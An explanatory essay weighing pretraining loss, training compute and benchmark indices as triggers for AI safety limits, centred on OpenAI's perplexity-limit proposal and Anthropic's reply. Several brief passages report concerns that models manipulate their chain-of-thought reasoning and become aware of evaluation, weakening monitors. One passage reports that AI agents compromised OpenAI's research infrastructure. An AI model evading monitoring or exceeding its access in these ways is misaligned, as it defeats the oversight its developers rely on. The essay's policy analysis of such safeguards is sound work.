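# Should AI Safety Thresholds Be Triggered by Pretraining Loss, Compute or Benchmarks?

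## What a safety threshold does and what it can be tied to

An AI safety threshold is a value, set in advance, at which a model's developer must meet stricter requirements. Once a model crosses it, the developer may have to run further tests, report to a regulator, protect the model against theft or stop training. Nobody can yet estimate the danger from an AI model with much confidence, so most thresholds are based on something easier to measure, on the assumption that danger rises with it.

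Laws mostly tie safety thresholds to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies' own safety policies mostly use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as another option in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text at an early stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) with Anthropic's loss data and several objections.

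A trigger is a measured value that obliges a developer to act when it is crossed. A limit is a trigger that development may not go past until the developer has met a stated condition.

### How a language model is made, and when each measure becomes available

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Before training, developers collect text, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the correct token more probable. The result is called a base model. Pretraining is often the stage that uses the most computation, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of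 the science by an international group of experts.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. It learns to do so in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Developers train the model on curated examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on tasks such as solving a science problem or writing working code. Finally, they combine the model with other components, such as a user interface and content filters, and release it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these stages often overlap and repeat.

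| Stage | What happens | What a developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Developers choose the model's size and its data | Training compute, as an estimate |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text | Loss, at any point in the run |
| Post-training | The model learns to follow instructions and solve tasks | Capabilities, on interim and final versions |
| Use | People and companies give the model tools and tasks | Capabilities in practice, and actual misuse |

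Compute is known first because developers can calculate it from the training plan. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens will need about 9 × 10^25 operations. Any later reinforcement learning adds to this total.

Developers can measure loss once pretraining is under way, using text kept out of the training corpus. Trial runs on smaller models let them forecast a large run's final loss fairly well. Unlike compute, loss reflects the result of training as well as its inputs.

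Most capability tests come late in a model's development, because a model has to follow instructions before testers can find out whether it can help with a task such as a cyberattack. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI's safety report on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b describes two rounds of testing. The company first tested the default version and found it below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capability. It then trained the model further, as an attacker might, in the biological and chemical domain and in the cyber domain, and its advisory group concluded that even this version stayed below the threshold. Testing only the default version would have shown little about the model's risks, since anyone can download and modify it.

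The interval between measuring pretraining loss and testing the finished model matters more than it used to. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the 2026 expert review, reports that developers increasingly use post-training to improve their models. Loss measured at the end of pretraining doesn't reflect those improvements.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to each true next token. For a text of N tokens:

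L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Suppose the held-out text begins "She put the kettle" and continues "on and made tea", and each of the last four words is one token. The model gives "on" a probability of 0.8, "and" 0.25, "made" 0.1 and "tea" 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.69. They add up to 4.61, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.15.

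Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), or about 3.2 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Half of the loss in the example comes from the word "made", because the logarithm makes the loss large when the true token is given a low probability. A better model that gave "made" a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.98 and a perplexity of 2.7.

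The same arithmetic applies to compression. An ideal code uses few bits for a token to which the model assigns a high probability and many for one to which it assigns a low probability. In the example, it would need about 6.6 bits for the four words together. Pachocki therefore treats prediction and compression as equivalent, and describes pretraining as training a compressor that the other methods of modern AI draw on.

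A rule based on loss has to account for the text as well as the model, because the same model will have one loss on computer code and another on poetry. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, explains that OpenAI's published figures give the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss itself, for 13 base models on one fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. The 13 figures can be compared with one another because the text is the same for every model.

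A model can also have a lower loss than another and still be less accurate. Suppose two models predict the same two tokens. Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and in the second case puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong token. Model B gives both correct tokens 0.55. Model B's top guess is right both times and model A's only once, yet model A has the lower average loss, 0.51 against 0.60. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also finds, by mathematical analysis, that perplexity will not always select the more accurate of two models. Such cases may largely average out over billions of tokens, but a low loss does not by itself guarantee correct answers.

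### Putting many capability tests on one scale

Capability tests also have a measurement problem, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) is informative only for a while. Bad and very bad models both score 0%, good and very good ones both score 100%, and models now go from one extreme to the other quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the results of about 200 models to combine about 40 benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

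The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then gives the expected score as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

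A statistical procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. If one model was scored on tests A and B and another on B and C, their results on B put all three tests on the same scale, so the procedure can rank models that have few tests in common.

The unit is a convention. Only the product of the slope and the difference between C and D enters the formula, so one could shift or stretch the whole scale and still predict the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and a gap of 10 points is half the distance between those two models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon,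 a measure of how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete.

The ECI is therefore useful for tracking trends but harder to use as a legal threshold. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score can shift. The uncertainty is also large compared with the gaps between competing models. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). A threshold of 153 would have covered Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2, although the evidence barely distinguished them.

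Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low average score despite being very capable in its field, which is a concern if that field is hacking. It publishes a separate index for cyber capability. According to the online reference note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

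### The harm and the proxy

Compute, loss and test scores are all proxies for harm, which is what regulators want to prevent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how closely each kind of threshold is tied to that harm.

A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of harm, as the highest acceptable probability of an outcome of a given severity. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An equivalent for AI might limit how many percentage points a system can add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind, but too unreliable for now to decide anything alone, because the risk estimates are so poor.

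Capability thresholds are tied to an ability, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Capability is a proxy for risk, because whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Compute is an even less direct proxy for risk, since it is a proxy for capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, better optimisation and new model designs can all raise capability at the same compute.

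Pretraining loss does not appear in this scheme, but it fits most naturally between compute and capability. It can reflect improvements in data and algorithms that a count of operations misses, but not what the model learns in post-training.

### Three jobs for a threshold

How good a proxy has to be depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. A threshold can be used to select the models that deserve scrutiny, to determine when a model has changed enough to need retesting, or to stop development.

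Errors do less harm when a threshold only selects models for further testing. Suppose two of twenty models are dangerous, and a threshold low enough to catch both also catches eight harmless ones. If crossing it leads only to testing, the result is eight unnecessary rounds of tests, and the tests then separate the dangerous models from the rest. If crossing it means a halt, eight harmless projects stop. Developers would press for a higher threshold, and one high enough to free all eight might let a dangerous model through, with no further check to catch it.

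A threshold for retesting, by contrast, can use a measure that reveals little about how dangerous a model is, provided the measure moves whenever capability does. A developer that retests each time the measure moves by a fixed amount will then catch a change in capability before it has gone far. This approach can miss improvements that don't move the measure.

Koessler and colleagues would similarly use compute as an initial filter, but never as the condition on which a risky activity may go ahead. Capability thresholds would be the main trigger for additional safety measures, including a pause. Kaplan takes a similar view of loss. He calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore mostly about what should make developers stop. Pachocki wants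 limits that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, although he would base them on other measurements besides perplexity.

### Four tests of a measure

**Does it predict danger?** A measure can track general ability closely and still miss the specific ability that causes harm. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties of this kind that Pachocki himself names: loss is detached from evaluations anyone can act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown. Loss cannot fall to zero because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how much more capable than today's models a model with the lowest possible loss would be.

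A threshold's warning is useful only if it comes while the developer can still act on it. A test of the finished model can prevent its release, but by then staff may be using the model and a thief could copy it. An earlier measure leaves more time to act but usually gives less information about the finished model.

**How easily can a developer game it?** A developer games a threshold by keeping the number on the permitted side without making the model any safer. Risk estimates are vulnerable because a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. It also gives them a reason to score low on benchmarks, whereas the usual worry is that developers inflate their scores.

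**Can an outsider check it?** A regulator or a rival has to be able to confirm the figure and know that it means the same thing at two companies. This can be difficult. Repeating OpenAI's series of loss measurements, for example, would require access to the base models and to the private code OpenAI tested them on.

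## How a limit on pretraining loss would work

Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. In it he released OpenAI's loss measurements, argued that loss tracks the main source of new AI abilities, and asked developers to agree on limits based on loss. The figures let competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki writes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

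### From predicting text to general ability

Pachocki thinks pretraining produces the intelligence that other techniques harness, so he believes surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at predicting text, which is equivalent to compressing it. A measure of compression could then serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

A model might gain new abilities as it gets better at prediction. Suppose a file of held-out code defines a function and, forty lines later, states what it should return for a certain input. A model that has learned only what code looks like will guess at the result, while one that can work out what the function does will give the right answer a high probability. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that token by 2.2 nats. To keep lowering its loss on many kinds of text, a model has to acquire many of the skills that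 people used to write them.

Most tokens need much less understanding than this, and the average loss combines both kinds. If one token in a hundred is as hard as the one in the example, raising the probability the model gives each hard token from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by 0.022. Raising the probability of every correct token by a relative 2.2% would lower the average loss by the same amount, perhaps without giving the model any new ability.

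### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table gives the values Pachocki connects with particular models and events, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The perplexities and bits per token are calculated from the loss.

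| Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token | Model or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | A model begins producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. It corresponds to a loss of 0.693, which is in the middle of Pachocki's window.

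Loss fell faster among the later models in OpenAI's series of 13. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

The steeper line covers less than a year of releases, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

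### The proposed rule

Pachocki wants developers to work out together how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to attack their safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe enough to use), by the time anyone first uses such a model. He also wants developers to share transparency standards (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Pachocki then proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. An industry standard would specify both the limit and the milestone, and Pachocki hopes further limits would follow in the same way.

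His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and a monitor searches that text for signs of misbehaviour. The method depends on developers leaving the reasoning unsupervised, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* had already argued in September 2026 that this arrangement was breaking down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports his three reasons: reasoning now blends with communication that OpenAI must supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming more intelligent without putting their thoughts into words.

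OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports. Loss therefore reflects what a model can do without writing its reasoning down. When loss falls, the model can probably do more without producing any written reasoning for a chain-of-thought monitor to check, which is a reason not to allow further reductions in loss until a better monitor exists.

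Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70. A company plans a training run and forecasts, from trials on smaller models, that the final loss will be 0.69. It could make the run smaller, or it could start the run as planned, measure the loss at regular intervals and stop at 0.70. It would then have a base model at the limit, which it could post-train and sell unless the rule covered post-training too. It could resume pretraining only after reaching the milestone.

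### What the proposal leaves open

According to Davidmanheim, three OpenAI employees (Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam) responded to early criticism by explaining that the company was not making a specific proposal. Several parts of a working rule are missing.

Pachocki does not say whether the first limit should be above, inside or below the window of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a forecast of where new abilities will appear. It is also unsettled whether all companies would use the same number. Kaplan reads the proposal as one that companies could adopt individually, whereas Pachocki asks for a metric that the industry can track across developers. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so a single limit on loss per token would be stricter for some than for others.

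The milestone is just as vaguely defined. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could mean a promising prototype, or a system that has caught real misbehaviour for months in daily use. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a strict milestone would turn the limit into an indefinite halt, and a lenient one would let developers continue on evidence they themselves consider weak.

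Pachocki has also not said who would enforce the rule. The Next Web reports that in September he wanted company safety commitments to become widely mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. The Rupture Brief finds no such outside check in the November essay. Without one, each company would measure its own pretraining loss and decide whether it had reached the milestone, while losing money every month it waited.

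The largest gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that it would not affect post-training. Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI therefore means to allow all post-training. The limit would miss considerable gains. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at the same loss, open-weight models have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include a second limit on finished models, but he hasn't said what that limit would measure.

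### The case for loss

Despite these gaps, loss condenses broad ability into one number, so regulators don't have to choose among dozens of tests and argue about their weights. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that OpenAI's figures still correlate well with perceived real-world performance, although they measure prediction and not success at tasks. This is an informal judgement, and OpenAI's series covers only code. A rule meant to capture general ability would be safer if it measured loss on several kinds of text.

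Loss also avoids the saturation that makes benchmarks go out of date. Four years after GPT-3.5, loss on OpenAI's set of code still separates the company's newest models from their predecessors. Loss must eventually flatten out as it nears its lowest possible value, but its fast decline in 2026 doesn't suggest that this will happen soon.

Another argument for using loss is that AI agents may find more efficient ways to pretrain a model, and these gains can show up in its loss even though a count of operations would miss them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of labour from AI agents for every human workday, according to The Next Web. This is why Pachocki says that a measure based on perplexity would work regardless of how far developers automate their research. For the same reason, Tenobrus, a commentator from METR whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks perplexity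 is much better than compute alone, though he is unsure that it is exactly the right metric for pacing.

Kaplan, who values pretraining loss for forecasting but has reservations about basing a limit on it, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore measure it before training the model to write software or carry out long tasks, while there is still time to strengthen security, prepare tests or stop.

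Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish and hoped other companies would do the same. Mowshowitz quotes her calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Her support doesn't depend on every company using the same scale. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons within one company's series matter most at first, and he called on Anthropic to release its own series, which Kaplan did on 4 December.

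### Loss as an early warning

The most ambitious argument for using loss is that it could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. A capability test can only detect abilities its designers thought of. Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated, which would make ordinary tests harder to trust.

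Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded to OpenAI's graph in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If the links between loss and ability became visible only afterwards, knowing a future loss value is little help in deciding what to prepare for.

Pachocki concedes part of this. He warns only that something important is likely to happen within a certain range of loss, and does not claim to know what the new abilities will be. There is little evidence for even this weaker claim. The results in mathematics came at a loss of about 0.76, but one such event cannot establish how far loss has to fall before the next one. Average loss also does not show whether a model has improved on a few hard tokens or slightly on all of them, so equal falls in loss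 need not bring equally important abilities.

A limit on pretraining loss can also miss progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. An alarm based on loss would have given almost no warning during that period. A sharp fall in loss may be a good reason to look for new abilities, but the search should continue even when loss is flat.

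Yudkowsky's objection does not rule out a limit, because not knowing what the next fall in loss will bring can itself be a reason to wait. But that reason applies equally at a loss of 0.75, 0.70 or 0.65, so the level of the limit needs some other justification.

Developers could set the limit at the lowest loss at which they have managed to monitor and control their models. This would tie the limit to the purpose of the rule. Some companies might already have passed such a limit. In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to The Next Web.

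They could instead limit each step, so that a new model's loss may be at most 0.02 below that of the last model to pass a safety review. One step would have taken about eleven months at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but would take less than seven weeks at the pace of 2026. Reviews that took longer than that would slow development. Nobody would have to forecast particular abilities, but the rule assumes that a small drop in loss brings a manageable change in ability, and there is little assurance of that in the record.

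A third way to set the limit is by agreement. Rivals who want to stop together need a common stopping point, and almost any number can work if they all accept it. But they may find it easiest to accept a number that none of them expects to reach soon.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that AI should increase human power and leave people in control. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

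Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes Altman and Brockman's two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

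Pachocki would lift a limit once people could understand and monitor models well enough. Altman and Brockman also think that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI (one that wants what its makers intended) if it were far beyond their understanding. Their limits could therefore rise both as confidence in safety measures grows and as people themselves become more capable.

Pretraining loss is poorly suited to this second purpose because it has no human reference point. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show how a model compares with a skilled programmer, let alone with a government trying to supervise it. To set a limit relative to people, developers would have to link loss to tasks that both people and models perform, so the rule would again depend on capability tests.

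Downes calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because limits that can evolve don't restrain anyone until someone states a number and the conditions for raising it. OpenAI can answer that it has already accepted some restraint. Altman and Brockman write that it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Pachocki has since used firmer language. In a 7 December interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted in The Rupture Brief, he said, "We must establish a stopping point."

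Altman has suggested that companies might settle the details through the White House accord on superintelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. He says the companies agreed there to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals. The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

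These commitments concern how companies supervise their work, so a loss limit would be a substantial addition. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the commitments include external audits, and that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. An external auditor with access to the base model and the test text could confirm a company's loss figure, but the companies would first have to agree on what they must do at a given loss.

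## Making loss comparable between models

An industry-wide limit would also need an agreed way to measure loss. According to Larsen and colleagues, the first difficulty Pachocki lists is comparing loss between companies. A model's loss depends on its tokenizer, the test text, any overlap between that text and the training data, how the text is formatted, how much of it the model reads at once, and when in training the developer measures it.

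### Tokenizers and bits per byte

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and companies design their own. One tokenizer may treat a common word as a single token, while another breaks it into two or three pieces. Short pieces are often easy to predict. After "kett", for example, "le" is almost certain. A tokenizer with shorter pieces therefore tends to lower the average loss per token, even if the model is no better at predicting the text as a whole.

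Suppose two models predict the same 100 bytes of text. (In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 25 | 32 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.87 |
| Total loss | 20 nats | 20 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Both models need 20 nats, or about 29 bits, to encode the passage, so they predict it equally well. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens makes this visible:

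bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A limit of 0.70 on loss per token would stop model B's developer and let model A's continue.

Davidmanheim pointed out this problem on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. He writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to any fixed limit. He reports that the three OpenAI employees who responded to early criticism said this was not hard to adjust for. The arithmetic is easy, since a company only has to count the tokens and bytes in its test text, and it can publish the ratio without revealing the text. Davidmanheim also objects that OpenAI left others to explain why its rule needs adjusting to be fair, which he thinks a good-faith proposal for a common rule shouldn't do.

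Changing tokenizers can also distort loss comparisons between one company's models. OpenAI moved from the cl100k tokenizer, used in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k in GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If o200k divided OpenAI's test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 on the old tokenizer. The graph would understate the improvement by 0.027, which is more than a year's progress at the pace of that period. The 3% is hypothetical. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing bits per byte for all 13 models.

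### The test text

Bits per byte puts losses from models with different tokenizers on the same scale, but the result still depends on the test text. Code is usually more predictable than prose because it follows strict rules and repeats names, so a test set with more code gives a lower loss.

The choice of test text can even change which of two models has the lower loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.6 on code and 2.2 on prose, and model B has 0.7 on code and 2.0 on prose, with the same tokenizer. Model B has the lower loss on a test set that is half code (1.35 versus 1.40), but model A has the lower loss on one that is four-fifths code (0.92 versus 0.96). A company that trains mainly on code would prefer the half-code test if it wanted to keep its model's loss above a limit.

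Training data matters for the same reason. A model does well on text that resembles what it was trained on, so its loss reflects both its general ability and the resemblance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public data and public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset, although this made the results noisier. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, far less than a frontier model needs. If the finding holds for larger models, however, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in data, the same changes that make loss on a fixed text hardest to interpret.

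### Overlap with the training data

A model can memorise its training text, especially text that appears several times. If some of that text is also in the test, which researchers call contamination, the model's loss on it will be very low regardless of how well the model predicts new text.

Even a little contamination can matter. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 on new code but has memorised 5% of the test set, where its loss is only 0.05. Its average loss will be about 0.76. That drop of nearly 0.04 equals more than a year and a half of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026.

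Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a loss limit would stop its developer too early. Even if a regulator considered this error harmless, the limit would be unfair, because a company that filtered its training data carefully could train a more capable model before reaching it than one that did not.

Using private code, as OpenAI does, greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it, because programmers often copy functions from public libraries, and the originals may be in the training corpus. A search for exact matches would miss copies with renamed variables.

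### Layout, context and timing

The layout of a text also affects its loss. A code file may or may not have its name and folder at the top, and a web page may keep its formatting commands or contain only the bare text. A model trained only on one layout will do worse, at least at first, on another. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Kaplan notes that such a mismatch can raise measured loss without weakening the finished model.

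Context length is the amount of preceding text a model can use when it predicts a token. At the start of a file the model has little text to use, but later it has seen the programmer's habits and the names used in the code. Suppose a model's loss averages 1.2 over the first 500 tokens it reads and 0.7 after that. If the tester feeds it an 8,000-token file in one piece, the average loss is 0.731. If the tester cuts the file into four equal pieces and the model starts afresh on each, the average is 0.825. That difference of about 0.09 is larger than the 0.06 gap between the loss at which OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics (0.76) and the top of Pachocki's window (0.70).

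Loss also depends on when it is measured. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout pretraining. Towards the end of the run, they usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model's parameters, and loss tends to fall noticeably as they do. Many also finish by training on higher-quality text, often with more code and mathematics. A checkpoint from before these last steps will have a higher loss than one from after them in the same run. If one company counts the training on higher-quality text as pretraining and another counts it as post-training, their losses will be measured at different stages of development.

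Some of these differences would disappear if everyone followed the same written procedure for the format, context length and checkpoint. The choice of text and its relation to the training data are harder to standardise because companies will keep training on different data.

### Anthropic's curve and OpenAI's

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki gives the first series of losses from another company that can be compared with OpenAI's. The Rupture Brief reports that Anthropic also used its own codebase, and 机器之心 gives Anthropic's values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then stayed at 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models, from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, until February 2025. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has 0.237, and an internal model from November has 0.225.

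OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, more than three times that of Fable 5.2, but this ratio doesn't measure how much better Fable 5.2 predicts text. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The units alone could account for most of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is equivalent to 0.27 bits per byte if OpenAI's tokenizer averages four bytes per token on the company's test code, or 0.37 if it averages three.

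The shapes of loss curves in different units can be compared by percentage change, because a constant conversion factor cancels out. Anthropic's loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Both curves were fairly flat in 2024 and steeper in 2026.

The recent acceleration, however, looks smaller for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between April and November 2026, counting the internal model, it fell at about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast as before. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic rates rest on only a few data points. OpenAI may have made more progress in pretraining in 2026, perhaps because it was further behind, or its test may be more sensitive to whatever changed.

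Even the percentage reduction in loss depends on the test text. If Anthropic's test code contains more unpredictable details, such as arbitrary names and numbers, the same improvement in predicting the rest of the code will lower its loss by a smaller percentage. So the similarity between 24% and 23% could be a coincidence.

### Does OpenAI's curve reflect more training on code?

Toby Ord has criticised OpenAI's graph because of this link between training data and test text. According to Ivanov, Ord's concern is that OpenAI measures loss on code, while recent models are trained with more focus on code. Some of the steep fall in loss in 2026 might therefore come from a change in the data mix. Raschka also expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include.

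A model trained on more code is better at predicting code, so the fall in loss would be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence of the general intelligence that Pachocki wants to measure. This hardly matters to a regulator worried about hacking, or about AI systems that carry out AI research, who has good reason to care about code in particular. A regulator worried about biological weapons would learn less from the same fall in loss.

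Ivanov offers evidence against Ord's view. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and converted the results so they didn't depend on the tokenizer. He used three mixes of text (code, web text and miscellaneous material), each drawn from three datasets. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his main result, about how much models improve at a given loss, was much the same with each. He concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

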